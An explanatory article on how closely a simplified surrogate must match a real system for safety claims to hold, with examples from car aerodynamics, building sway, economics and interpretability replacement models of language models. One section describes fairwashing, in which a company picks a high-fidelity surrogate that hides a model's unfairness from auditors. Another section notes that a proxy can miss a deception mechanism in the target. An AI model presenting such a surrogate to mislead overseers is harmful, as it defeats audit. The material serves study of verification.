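# How good a simplified surrogate must be to support safety claims about the real system

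## What a surrogate is and how a safety claim comes to rest on one

A surrogate is a simpler model that people study in place of a target system to draw conclusions about it. The target may be a real object, such as a car or a building, or a full model that is too slow, too large or too opaque to work with directly. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) traces the practice back to the response surfaces of George Box and K. B. Wilson, which are compact formulas that relate a system's settings to its result. In the paper's notation, a system turns a list of inputs μ into an output x(μ), and a surrogate is a function S that takes less computation to evaluate and for which S(μ) ≈ x(μ).

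A surrogate matters for safety when someone relies on S to conclude that x stays within a limit, such as that a building will not sway too far in an earthquake or that a language model will not help with a crime. The person who approves this conclusion has usually examined the surrogate far more closely than the system that could do the harm.

### Surrogates in four fields

Engineers predict the aerodynamic forces on an unbuilt race car by solving the equations of fluid flow numerically over a fine mesh. *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026), a project of IBM Research and the car maker Dallara, reports that one high-fidelity run takes tens of thousands of core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). The team assembled 625 simulated flows around a Le Mans prototype and trained a neural network to predict the pressure and friction on the car's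 surface directly. Such a network is an emulator, a surrogate that learns the input-output relation of a simulation from examples. Its drag predictions differed from the simulation's by 0.6% on average, and its downforce predictions by 0.7%. Dallara had set error thresholds in advance. For drag, the predictions for all 20 parts of the car met the threshold for usability, and those for 18 parts met the threshold for replacing the simulation.

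A reduced-order model keeps the system's own equations and solves them with far fewer unknowns. Engineers describe a vibrating structure by its states, the numbers that fix its motion at an instant. The Los Angeles hospital building in *Data-driven and low-rank implementations of Balanced Singular Perturbation Approximation* (2023) has eight floors, each of which can shift in two directions and rotate. That makes 24 positions and, with a velocity for each, 48 states. Many states hardly matter on their own, because the parts of a structure tend to move together. *An Operator Inference Oriented Approach for Mechanical Systems* (2022) reduces a structural model of the International Space Station from 135 coordinates to four. The procedure starts from seven seconds of simulated motion under a smoothly oscillating push. A matrix calculation ranks patterns of combined movement by how much of that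 motion each accounts for, and the smaller model keeps the top four, which is enough to hold the approximation error below 1%. The paper then tests the smaller model in a 21-second run with the same push.

Economists often have no full model to simplify. Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how much a higher fuel tax would reduce driving. An economist fits a regression, an equation that relates past fuel sales to past prices and incomes, and finds that sales fell by about 3% when prices rose by 10%. The ministry then uses the equation to forecast the effect of the new tax. The target system is the economy, and the equation stands in for millions of drivers, who may change their habits once the policy changes.

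The surrogate of a language model needs a little background. A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new one. The numbers that appear inside the network for a particular input are its activations, and a single position in such a list is a neuron. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one place in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then reworks the numbers at each place separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

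layer output = layer input + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Anyone who has the weights can read every one of these numbers. Interpreting them is harder, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this in its survey of interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally.

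In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got around this by replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse, more readable network trained to predict the output of one of a language model's internal layers from that layer's input. "Sparse" means that few of its units, called features, respond at any one token, in this case roughly a hundred out of as many as ten million. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as being inside an acronym. The team used cross-layer transcoders, whose features also feed later layers. The result is a replacement model, a language model in which more readable approximations replace some of the parts. On a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases, the largest version chose the same next token as the original half the time.

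The airflow emulator is built to run fast, while people use the replacement model because it is easier to understand. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, make the same distinction between engineering emulators and the interpretable proxies of machine learning. They also note that an emulator can leave its user with less insight than before, because it adds another layer of assumptions and uncertainty between the inputs and the physical response.

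The word "surrogate" has two other meanings. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial records in place of the outcome patients care about, such as strokes. In AI, a surrogate can also be a smaller or more open model that researchers test in place of a larger or closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt produced it.

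### The inference in three lines

A safety claim that rests on a surrogate has this form:

1. The surrogate has property P.
2. What holds of the surrogate also holds, within a stated margin, of the target system.
3. So the target system has property P.

The middle line is the bridging claim. Suppose a reduced-order model of the hospital building sways by at most 80 millimetres in a chosen set of earthquakes, and that damage begins at 100. The safety margin, the distance between the predicted value and the limit at which harm begins, is then 20 millimetres. Suppose also that the approximation error, the difference between the surrogate's answer and the target system's answer to the same question, never exceeds 15 millimetres in those earthquakes. The real building then sways by at most 95 millimetres, so the conclusion follows. If the error can reach 25 millimetres, the building could sway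 by as much as 105, so the model's result is not enough to rule out damage.

Almost all the risk is in the bridging claim. Checking that the surrogate has P is comparatively easy because its makers designed it to be easy to examine. An engineer can run it thousands of times overnight, or prove things about it if it is small enough, so mistakes at this step are easy to find. The step to the conclusion is plain logic. The bridging claim is harder to check because it is partly about the target system, and people built the surrogate because that system is hard to examine. Checking the claim under every condition would mean running the target system under every condition, which would make the surrogate unnecessary. In practice, people have a sample of comparisons, or a mathematical argument with assumptions of its own. A surrogate's coverage is the share of relevant inputs, conditions or internal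 computation over which they have checked it. For the four-coordinate space station, the published test covers a longer stretch of time than the fitting did, but only one kind of push.

Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, show how badly a bridging claim can fail. They took five airflow emulators trained on a set of simulated notchback road cars and tested them, without further training, on a second set that included fastbacks and estates. The best of the five had a pressure error of 0.037 on its own dataset, but its error on the second set was 1.271, the worst of the five. The emulator had not changed, so everything that had been true of it was still true. An emulator also produces a pressure map as quickly for an unfamiliar car as for a familiar one, and nothing in the map indicates when it is wrong.

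A bridging claim also holds for some properties and not others. Thumiger and colleagues report that their emulator tends to smooth out steep changes in pressure. On the splitter, a flat panel at the front of the car, it reproduced a vortex but underpredicted the sharpest pressure gradients. Its small average error therefore supports claims about the car's total drag much better than claims about the peak load on a thin panel. This is why the context of use matters, meaning the specific question, conditions and decision for which someone relies on the model.

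### Surrogate error and parent-model error

The 0.6% error in drag is a distance between two computer programs. The full model that a surrogate imitates, which Giacomini and Díez call the full-order model, is its parent, and the parent has errors of its own. If w is the drag of the real car, x the simulation's value and S the emulator's, then

|w − S| ≤ |w − x| + |x − S|

The last term is the surrogate's error relative to its parent, and the term before it is the parent's error relative to the real world. Dallara's simulation uses a simplified car, solves for a steady average flow, and represents turbulence with an approximate formula. If the simulation's results were 3% off from the real car's, even a perfect emulator of the simulation would be 3% off, and one with a further error of 0.6% could be about 3.6% off. The errors might cancel, but nobody should count on that.

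Verification establishes that the computer solved a model's equations correctly, and validation compares the model with the thing it represents. Validation is an ambiguous term for surrogates. An emulator represents a simulation, so a team can honestly call it validated after comparing it only with other simulations. For example, *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes a 270-state benchmark for the flexing of the space station's Zvezda module, with jet controls as inputs and gyroscope readings as outputs. *Data-driven Implementations of Various Generalizations of Balanced Truncation* (2025) cuts a 270-state station model to 30 states and finds that the error falls as the reduced model grows. That error is the difference between two sets of equations and involves no comparison with the module in orbit.

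Real comparisons often mix the two kinds of error. The car datasets in the transfer study differ in air speed and simulation method as well as body shape. One simulation follows the larger eddies through time, while the other solves for a steady flow. Part of the error of 1.271 is therefore a disagreement between two parent models. Nerrise and colleagues prove a bound that separates the parts. Under their assumptions, the gap between the emulator's average errors on two datasets is at most a constant times the distance between the car shapes, plus a term for differences in the simulated physics, which comparing shapes cannot reveal. The fuel-tax regression, by contrast, has no parent model, so all of its error is error against the world.

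A similar split occurs in machine learning. A trained network is a model of its training data, and a simple surrogate may match the network closely while losing what the network learned about the data. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports several cases in which surrogates that matched a network's predictions well were worse at predicting the data than plain linear models built without using the network.

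Most safety claims in AI interpretability, however, are about what the network itself computes. The network is the product people use rather than a model of something else, so the parent is the target system and there is no gap between parent and world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations of a network as surrogates for answering questions about it, such as what it would output if someone forced one activation to a chosen value. Answering that kind of question requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, a setting or an internal value to see what depends on it. Researchers with the weights can make the same intervention on the real network and compare the result with the surrogate's answer. Unlike an engineer with one space station, they can repeat this test thousands of times.

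This is an advantage over the other fields, but it has limits. Only those who hold the weights have it. Chlenski and colleagues note that outsiders reach most deployed models through a paid interface, which gives them at best the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Even those with the weights can't try every prompt. And a claim that extends beyond the network, such as that no customer will come to harm, also depends on users, tools and other outside conditions that no study of the weights includes.

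### Matching outputs and matching steps

Two programs can add the whole numbers from 1 to n, one by adding them in turn and the other by computing n(n + 1)/2. They agree on every input but share almost none of their steps. Behavioural fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target system's outputs, so either program is a perfect surrogate for the other by that measure. Mechanistic faithfulness is how far the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps, and both programs fail by that measure. Changing the running total halfway through the first program reveals the difference, because the second program doesn't keep a running total.

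Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that for many prediction tasks, several trained models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features of the input. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. Ameisen and colleagues can add corrections to their replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's on a single prompt, but they stress that even an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They therefore disturb both models in the same way and check whether the models respond alike.

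How much this matters depends on P. A claim about total drag needs only behavioural fidelity, so the emulator can skip the equations of fluid flow. A claim that a language model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users is about the model's internal steps. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers who find no such mechanism in the proxy cannot conclude that the target lacks one, because the two may compute the same output differently.

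## State the claim and choose an error measure that fits it

"The building is safe in an earthquake" could refer to its usual sway or its chance of collapse. A surrogate can support one claim and not the other, so whoever makes the argument has to state P precisely enough to show which errors would make the conclusion false.

### Five kinds of safety claim

The classification below groups claims by the kind of error that would invalidate them. It is provisional, not a standard from the literature.

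| Kind of claim | For a building | For a language model | What the surrogate must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | The mean sway in the region's earthquakes is under 40 mm | The model refuses at least 95% of criminal requests | The average over typical conditions |
| Rare failure | Fewer than 1 earthquake in 10,000 causes a sway of over 100 mm | Fewer than one conversation in a million yields usable instructions for a weapon | Which side of the limit each case falls on |
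| Worst case | No earthquake in a chosen set causes a sway of over 100 mm | No prompt of up to 50 tokens yields such instructions | Every case in the set, to within the safety margin |
| Response to an intervention | Dampers on the roof would cut the sway by a quarter | Turning off one feature would stop the model from giving such instructions | Behaviour after the change |
| Absence of a mechanism | No storey is weak enough for a collapse to start there | The model has no mechanism for deceiving its users | The internal steps, including those that rarely matter |

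Average claims are the most forgiving. If x is the true sway and S the surrogate's, then

|mean of x − mean of S| ≤ mean of |x − S|

so an average error of 2 millimetres can shift the mean sway by 2 millimetres at most, and by less when overestimates and underestimates cancel. The same figure is no help with a worst-case claim. A surrogate that is exact in 99 earthquakes out of 100 and wrong by 200 millimetres in the other one also has an average error of 2 millimetres. A worst-case claim needs a limit on the largest error, like the 15 millimetres in the hospital example. With rare failures, the size of an error matters less than where it occurs. An error of 30 millimetres does no harm when the building sways by 20, while an error of 1 millimetre can reverse the verdict when it sways by 99.5.

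Claims about interventions concern a system that does not exist yet, such as the building with dampers or the economy with a higher fuel tax. Agreement with the undisturbed system is weak evidence for these claims, because a surrogate can match past records by relying on variables that merely happened to be correlated. Claims that a mechanism is absent are the hardest to support with a surrogate. The mechanism might be in a part of the target system that the surrogate leaves out, or in a part that rarely affects the output, so coverage has to include the internal computation as well as the inputs.

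### Specifying the error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a compact way to write down what a surrogate is for. Its specification has three parts:

- a distribution of questions, which fixes what people will ask about the target system and how often;
- a class of admissible surrogates, such as all straight-line formulas or all models with at most four coordinates;
- a discrepancy measure, which turns the difference between two answers into a number.

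For the hospital, the questions could be "How far does the top floor move in this earthquake?", with each earthquake weighted by how often its like occurs, and the discrepancy could be the difference in millimetres. Write Q for the distribution of questions, T(q) for the target's answer to question q, S(q) for the surrogate's answer and D for the discrepancy measure. The expected error of the surrogate is then

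L(S) = E[ D(T(q), S(q)) ], with q drawn from Q

where E stands for the average over the questions. The residual risk is the smallest value of L(S) that any surrogate in the admissible class can reach. If it is high, the class is wrong for the job, and neither more data nor better fitting will help.

An experiment in *Faithful to What?* shows a residual risk about as bad as it can be. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network on data from the curve y = x·sin(x), with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The admissible surrogates were straight lines, and the measure of fit was

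R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's output)

An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant guess at the network's average output. The network learned the curve well, with an R² of 0.98 against the data, but the straight line's R² against the network was −0.01. Because the curve is symmetric about zero, a slope that fits one half is wrong for the other, so no straight line could do better than an almost flat one.

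A low residual risk shows only that some surrogate in the class does well on the chosen questions. Researchers still have to find that surrogate, and several incompatible ones may do equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. Researchers also can't compute the exact minimum error for a large network, so they report the error of the best surrogate they found, estimated from a sample of questions.

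The specification also exposes a common mistake: measuring a quantity other than the one the claim is about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of probes, simple classifiers trained to read a concept off a network's activations. A probe's accuracy measures whether the activations contain information about the concept, but researchers sometimes report it as evidence that the network computes the concept, which is a claim about internal steps.

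### The same surrogate under different questions

The paper's smallest worked example has one input, two internal parts that both copy it, and an output that is on if either part is on. It works like a fire alarm in which a smoke detector feeds two wires, A and B, and the bell rings if either wire is live. Suppose the surrogate is a diagram of the alarm that leaves out wire B.

If the only question is whether the bell rings with or without smoke, this surrogate's expected error is zero, because both systems ring when there is smoke and stay silent when there is none. But the surrogate can be wrong about interventions. If someone cuts wire A during a fire, the real bell still rings through wire B, but the surrogate predicts silence. If a fault makes wire B permanently live, the real bell rings all day, but the surrogate predicts that it rings only when there is smoke.

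Suppose smoke is present half the time, and Q gives equal weight to five cases: the undisturbed alarm, wire A forced off, wire A forced on, wire B forced off and wire B forced on. The surrogate is wrong half the time when A is forced off and half the time when B is forced on, and right otherwise. Its expected error is (0 + ½ + 0 + 0 + ½)/5, or 20%. The error rose from zero to 20% because the set of questions changed, while the alarm and the surrogate stayed the same. A surrogate that includes both wires has zero error under either set of questions.

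Removing questions can only enlarge the set of surrogates with zero error, so someone can make a favoured surrogate look good by asking fewer questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that the specification does not prevent this. However, the specification does require people to declare their questions, so readers can see which ones are missing.

Even for a single decision by a single model, the right error measure depends on what the explanation claims. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the notice names the applicant's debts, it could mean that the debts alone were enough for a refusal, or that the application would have passed without them. Researchers have a test for each reading. The sufficiency test keeps the named factors, removes everything else and checks whether the model's output stays the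 same. The comprehensiveness test removes the named factors and checks whether the output changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the fire alarm example, wire A passes the sufficiency test because it is enough to ring the bell when there is smoke, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the bell still rings without it.

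Shanklin and colleagues conclude that more work on the measures will not settle such disagreements, because each measure tests a different claim. People have to decide which claim the setting calls for. Shanklin and colleagues also treat the rule for combining many comparisons into one score as a separate choice. Most measures take the mean, as the expected-error formula does, but a worst-case claim should use the worst single comparison.

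### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure for rare failure

Suppose a language model gives dangerous help on 1 in 1,000 requests in a large set, and a surrogate predicts "safe" for every request. The two agree on 99.9% of requests, but the surrogate misses every failure, so a failure rate estimated from it would be zero.

A second surrogate might flag all 1,000 failures but also mistakenly flag 10,000 harmless requests. It is worse by average accuracy, since it agrees with the model on only 99% of requests and makes ten times as many errors as the first. But it supports a true and useful claim, that the model fails on at most 1.1% of requests. It also narrows the search for failures to 11,000 cases, which someone could run through the real model.

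A short inequality shows where the limit lies. If the surrogate and the target disagree on a share d of inputs, then

|target's failure rate − surrogate's failure rate| ≤ d

If the disagreement rate d is 0.1% and the surrogate predicts no failures, the target's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.1%. To support a claim of one failure in a million this way, the surrogate would have to disagree with its target on fewer than one input in a million. The true failure rate rises if users seek out requests that the surrogate wrongly rates as safe.

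Changing Q gives a measure that fits the claim better. If the questions come only from requests on which the model fails, the surrogate that always predicts "safe" has an error of 100%. But this measure requires first finding enough failures of the real model, and they are rare.

### Failure probabilities from a surrogate

Structural engineers describe failure with a function g that is negative when the system fails, for example 100 millimetres minus the building's sway. The failure probability is the chance that g is below zero when the inputs vary at random. Monte Carlo sampling estimates it directly by drawing random inputs, running the full model on each and counting the failures. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, mention a rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least ten failures in the sample. For a failure rate of one in a million,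 that takes about ten million runs. A shortcut is to build a surrogate of g and count the failures it predicts instead.

Li and Xiu show that this can give the wrong failure probability however accurate the surrogate is. In their simplest counterexample, g is zero for every input, which counts as safe, so the true failure probability is 0. The surrogate is the constant −1/N. If N is a million, the surrogate's error is one millionth everywhere, but its value is always negative, which counts as failure, so its failure probability is 1. Increasing N makes the error smaller, but the surrogate's failure probability remains 1.

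Their other counterexample has a g that jumps from −1 to 0 halfway along the range of inputs, so the true failure probability is one half. Polynomials, a common choice of surrogate, oscillate on either side of a jump. On the safe half, the surrogate therefore falls below zero about half the time, so the estimated failure probability is about three quarters. Adding terms to the polynomial reduces the average squared error towards zero, but the estimate stays near three quarters.

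Both cases are artificial, because the target sits exactly on its limit over a whole range of inputs. A surrogate can only get a verdict wrong where its error is at least as large as the target's distance from the limit, and most real systems spend little of their time that close. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, turn this into a condition. They assume that the probability of landing within a distance τ of the limit is at most a constant times τ^κ, for small τ. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most another constant times

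(root-mean-square error)^(2κ/(κ + 2))

If the inputs spread smoothly across the limit, κ is 1 and the exponent is 2/3. Cutting the surrogate's error by a factor of 1,000 then cuts this bound by a factor of 100. So accuracy does eventually help in ordinary systems, although the counterexamples alone suggest otherwise. But the bound falls more slowly than the error, and when the failure probability is very small, only a very small share of verdicts can be wrong.

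### Sending the close cases back to the full model

Li and Xiu's remedy is a hybrid method that uses the surrogate for clear cases and the full model for close ones:

1. Build a surrogate of g.
2. Choose a threshold γ.
3. Draw a large number of random inputs and run the surrogate on all of them.
4. Wherever the surrogate's value lies within γ of zero, run the full model and use its verdict instead.
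5. Count the failures.

The method comes with a guarantee. Outside the band, a wrong verdict requires an error larger than γ, and errors that large cannot be common if the root-mean-square error is small. To get the failure probability right to within ε, apart from the chance variation of sampling, it is enough to choose

γ > (root-mean-square error) / √ε

Suppose a surrogate of the hospital has a root-mean-square error of 1 millimetre. To estimate the failure probability to within 0.01, γ must exceed 10 millimetres, so the engineer reruns every earthquake with a predicted sway of roughly 90 to 110 millimetres. For 0.0001, γ must exceed 100 millimetres. The band then covers every predicted sway up to 200 millimetres, so the surrogate saves hardly any reruns. If the engineer could prove that the error never exceeds 1 millimetre, a γ of 1 millimetre would be enough for any ε.

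Engineers seldom know the surrogate's error this well, so Li and Xiu also give a version that needs no threshold. It ranks the samples by how close the surrogate's output is to the limit, replaces the surrogate's results for the closest 100 with full-model results, then does the same for the next 100, and stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. They tested it on an equation for exponential decay with a random rate, for which a million full-model runs gave a failure probability of 0.003561. With a surrogate made of polynomials up to degree 15, the method reproduced that figure exactly after 200 full-model runs. With polynomials up to degree 5, it stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the full-model figure. An unchanged estimate can therefore still be wrong, because the surrogate may misclassify samples further from the limit than those already rerun.

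This version would fail completely with the always-safe surrogate of the language model. That surrogate gives every request the same verdict and marks none as a close call, so it provides no reason to rerun the requests on which the model fails before any others. The hybrid method works when a surrogate's mistakes are mostly on close calls, which is plausible for a swaying building but not a safe assumption for a language model, where a small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

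The choice of which cases to run on the full model also matters while engineers are building the surrogate. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) warns that too few samples, or badly spread ones, bias the estimate. Gao and Karniadakis measured the effect on a test problem with four separate failure regions and a total failure probability of 1.21 in a million, which they established with a billion runs. Their method repeatedly picks new training cases that are close to the estimated failure boundary and different from existing ones. It averaged about 190 full-model runs per estimate, and its mean estimate was off by 2.4%. When they picked new cases at random from the same pool of candidates, about 210 runs gave an error of 38.7%. That error was in the dangerous direction, since random selection underestimated the failure probability at 0.76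 in a million.

### A close match to the network that loses its advantage

Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance costs measures how much of a neural network's advantage over a linear baseline a surrogate can lose, even when it imitates the network closely. It compares three models on the same data: a neural network that predicts a person's costs, a linear baseline fitted to the real costs, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions.

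| Model | R² against the real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed a plain linear formula by 0.09, but the surrogate did worse than the formula by 0.11. This was despite the surrogate's R² of 0.92 against the network, which most people would call high fidelity.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, since a linear formula cannot reproduce what the network gains by being nonlinear. But that does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the baseline. If the network had learned the true pattern perfectly, its best linear imitation would be the same formula as the best linear fit to the data, and the two would score the same. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 must come from errors in the network, which the surrogate copied, or from the way the models were fitted. A surrogate should copy the network's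 errors if it is meant to show what the network does, but not if it is meant to show what drives insurance costs.

Eshbaugh's other real dataset, on California house prices, shows that one fidelity score is a poor guide to performance on the task. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income and tested them separately on the lowest and highest tenths. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the highest tenth. But its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the highest tenth. The network predicted prices less accurately in the highest tenth than in the middle group, which a measure of agreement between the two models could not reveal. In the lowest tenth, the R² against the network fell to 0.289, so even a claim about the network alone would need a different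 verdict for those homes.

### Fairwashing

The misleading fit in these examples was accidental, but a company that chooses which surrogate to show an auditor can also produce one on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named and demonstrated this practice in *Fairwashing*. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions and demand an explanation, and the company gives them a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model.

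The model in their main test predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicted a high income, and it came to 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Their program then searched for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × (disagreement with the model) + β × (unfairness) + λ × (number of rules)

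where β and λ set how much weight unfairness and length receive. It produced 50 candidates for each of 12 settings. From those with at most half the model's unfairness, they picked the one that agreed with the model most often. It matched 90.8% of the model's decisions and had an unfairness of 0.058. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence put gender second for the real model and last for the rule list. The same procedure on criminal records from Florida, with race as the sensitive attribute, cut the unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%, which might make an auditor suspicious.

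High fidelity offers little protection because it measures how often the surrogate agrees with the model, regardless of which group the disagreements favour. Lowering the gap from 0.13 to 0.058 requires changing at most 3.6% of all decisions, provided that the changes all favour the same group. A surrogate allowed to disagree with the model on 9.2% of cases can make more than twice that many changes.

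The 2019 experiment left open whether such a rule list would still match the model's decisions for people outside the group that complained. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on four datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* and found that the fairwashed surrogates did about as well on new people. On the census data, surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness matched more than 92% of its decisions. Requiring a higher score or new test cases would therefore catch few fairwashed surrogates.

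A better check is to compute fidelity separately for each group, since a surrogate that hides unfairness must depart from the model unevenly across groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this check and its weakness. Any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups, so the result can raise suspicion but isn't conclusive. If an auditor can query the real model, it is simpler to measure the gap between the two groups in the model's own decisions, since that gap is what the claim is about.

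## Turn a proven error bound into a safety margin

The strongest kind of bridging claim is a proof that the approximation error never exceeds a number e under the conditions that matter. If harm begins at a limit M and the surrogate predicts S, the true value x satisfies

x ≤ S + e

so the target is safe whenever the safety margin, M − S, is larger than e.

If the reduced-order model of the hospital predicts a peak of 92 millimetres and the limit is 100, a proven error bound of 5 millimetres is enough to show that the true peak stays below the limit. A bound of 10 is too large, because the true peak could then be anywhere from 82 to 102. Since that range doesn't prove that damage will occur either, someone must build a more accurate surrogate, prove a tighter bound or run the full model to find out.

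Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, use the same rule in formal verification, where the aim is to prove that no possible run of a system enters an unsafe region. They enlarge the unsafe region by the error bound on every side and check that the reduced model stays outside it. Conversely, if the reduced model goes into the original unsafe region by more than the error bound, the target enters it too. With a bound of 5 millimetres, a predicted peak below 95 proves the building safe, a peak above 105 proves it unsafe, and anything in between proves neither.

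Subtracting the error bound e is easy, and most of the work goes into proving it. Each neural network needs its own proof, computed from its weights. Stable linear systems are easier because one formula gives the bound for all of them.

### Balanced truncation

In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the response, and the responses to two inputs add up. The system is stable if it settles back to rest when left alone. A building that sways only a little is roughly linear and stable. Engineers write such a system as

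v′ = Av + Bu, y = Cv

where u is the input (the shaking of the ground), v lists the states, v′ is their rate of change, y is the output (the movement of the top floor), and A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers, or matrices.

Balanced truncation shrinks the system by removing states that contribute little to the path from input to output. A state can contribute little because the input hardly moves it or because its movement hardly shows in the output. Neither reason is enough alone, since a state that is hard to move may have a large effect once it does move. The method therefore combines the two:

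1. Compute two matrices called Gramians. P measures how easily the input moves each combination of states, and Q measures how strongly each combination shows in the output. They are the solutions of AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns.
2. Change coordinates so that both Gramians become the same matrix, with non-zero numbers only on its diagonal. In these coordinates, the states that are hard to move are also the ones that are hard to observe.
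3. Rank the states by the numbers on that diagonal, the Hankel singular values. MathWorks' *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction*, a guide to engineering software, describes them as each state's relative contribution of energy.
4. Keep the states with the largest values and delete the others from the equations.

Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the Tigthness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, set out the guarantee that comes with this procedure. The reduced model is stable, and

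‖full system − reduced model‖ ≤ 2 × (sum of the dropped Hankel singular values)

The double bars stand for the H-infinity norm, which is the largest factor by which a system amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency. Here it applies to the difference between the two models' outputs. An engineer can calculate the bound before running the reduced model.

If a five-state system has Hankel singular values of 10, 3, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005, keeping two states gives an error bound of 2 × (0.1 + 0.02 + 0.005) = 0.25.

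| States kept | Sum of dropped values | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.125 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Adding a second state to the surrogate cuts the error bound by a factor of 25, but adding a third cuts it by only a factor of five, so two states are a reasonable choice unless the safety margin is very thin.

The true error can be as large as the bound. The two are equal when the procedure drops a single value, so the four-state model in the table has an error of exactly 0.01. Reiter and colleagues prove that they are also equal for a larger family of systems with one input and one output, in which the deleted part has a certain symmetry. They first noticed this in a model of a power system.

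Computing exact Gramians for a large system can take too long, so engineers use approximate ones. *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) points out that the standard error bound assumes exact Gramians and, strictly speaking, does not apply to a model reduced with approximate ones. The paper derives separate bounds for that case. An engineer who uses the standard bound for a very large model may therefore be relying on a theorem whose conditions the model does not meet.

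### Signal energy and peaks

The 0.25 in the example limits the energy of the error. Engineers measure the size of a signal by squaring it, adding up the squares over time and taking the square root. The bound means that an input of size 1 produces an error of size 0.25 at most. But damage to a building depends on its largest movement, and a brief spike can be large while containing little energy. An error of 2.5 that lasts a hundredth of a second has a size of 2.5 × √0.01 = 0.25, so the energy bound alone doesn't rule out a momentary error ten times as large as the number in the table.

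If the input oscillates steadily between −1 and 1, the bound limits the peak error to 0.25 in either direction once the error has settled into a steady oscillation. This isn't enough for an earthquake, which is too short and irregular for the error to settle this way.

The usual bound also assumes that the system starts at rest, but a building may still be swaying from an earlier shock. Tran and colleagues deal with both problems by splitting the error into two parts, one caused by the starting state and one by the input. They bound each part for every output at every moment and add the two bounds. The sum is in the same units as the safety limit, so an engineer can subtract it from the limit.

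An earlier method was impractical because it bounded the first part of the error by simulating the system from every corner of a box of possible starting states. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the hospital model, with 48 states, would need about 280 trillion simulations. Tran and colleagues' method needs far fewer. They used it to reduce systems of around a thousand states to tens of states while keeping the error bound small enough to settle the safety questions they tested.

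### Small errors under feedback

In all these examples the surrogate and the target receive the same input. With feedback their inputs can differ, because a controller compares the measured output with the desired value and uses the difference to set the next input. An error in the output therefore alters the input, which alters the output again.

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control software, compares three systems to illustrate this. It describes each system by its transfer function, a formula for how the system responds to inputs of different frequencies. In the formula, s stands for the rate of change. "Unit feedback" means that the controller's input to the system is the desired output minus the measured output.

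| System | Transfer function | Without feedback | With unit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100/(s + 1) | Stable | Stable |
| Lagged | 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | Almost the same as the first | Unstable |
| Growing | 100/(s − 1) | Unstable | Almost the same as the first |

The first system obeys y′ = −y + 100u, so its output dies away when the input is zero. The growing system obeys y′ = y + 100u, so any disturbance gets larger when the input is zero. Suppose a controller sets u = −y to hold the output at zero. The equations become y′ = −101y and y′ = −99y. Both outputs now shrink to almost zero within a tenth of a second, and the two systems behave almost identically.

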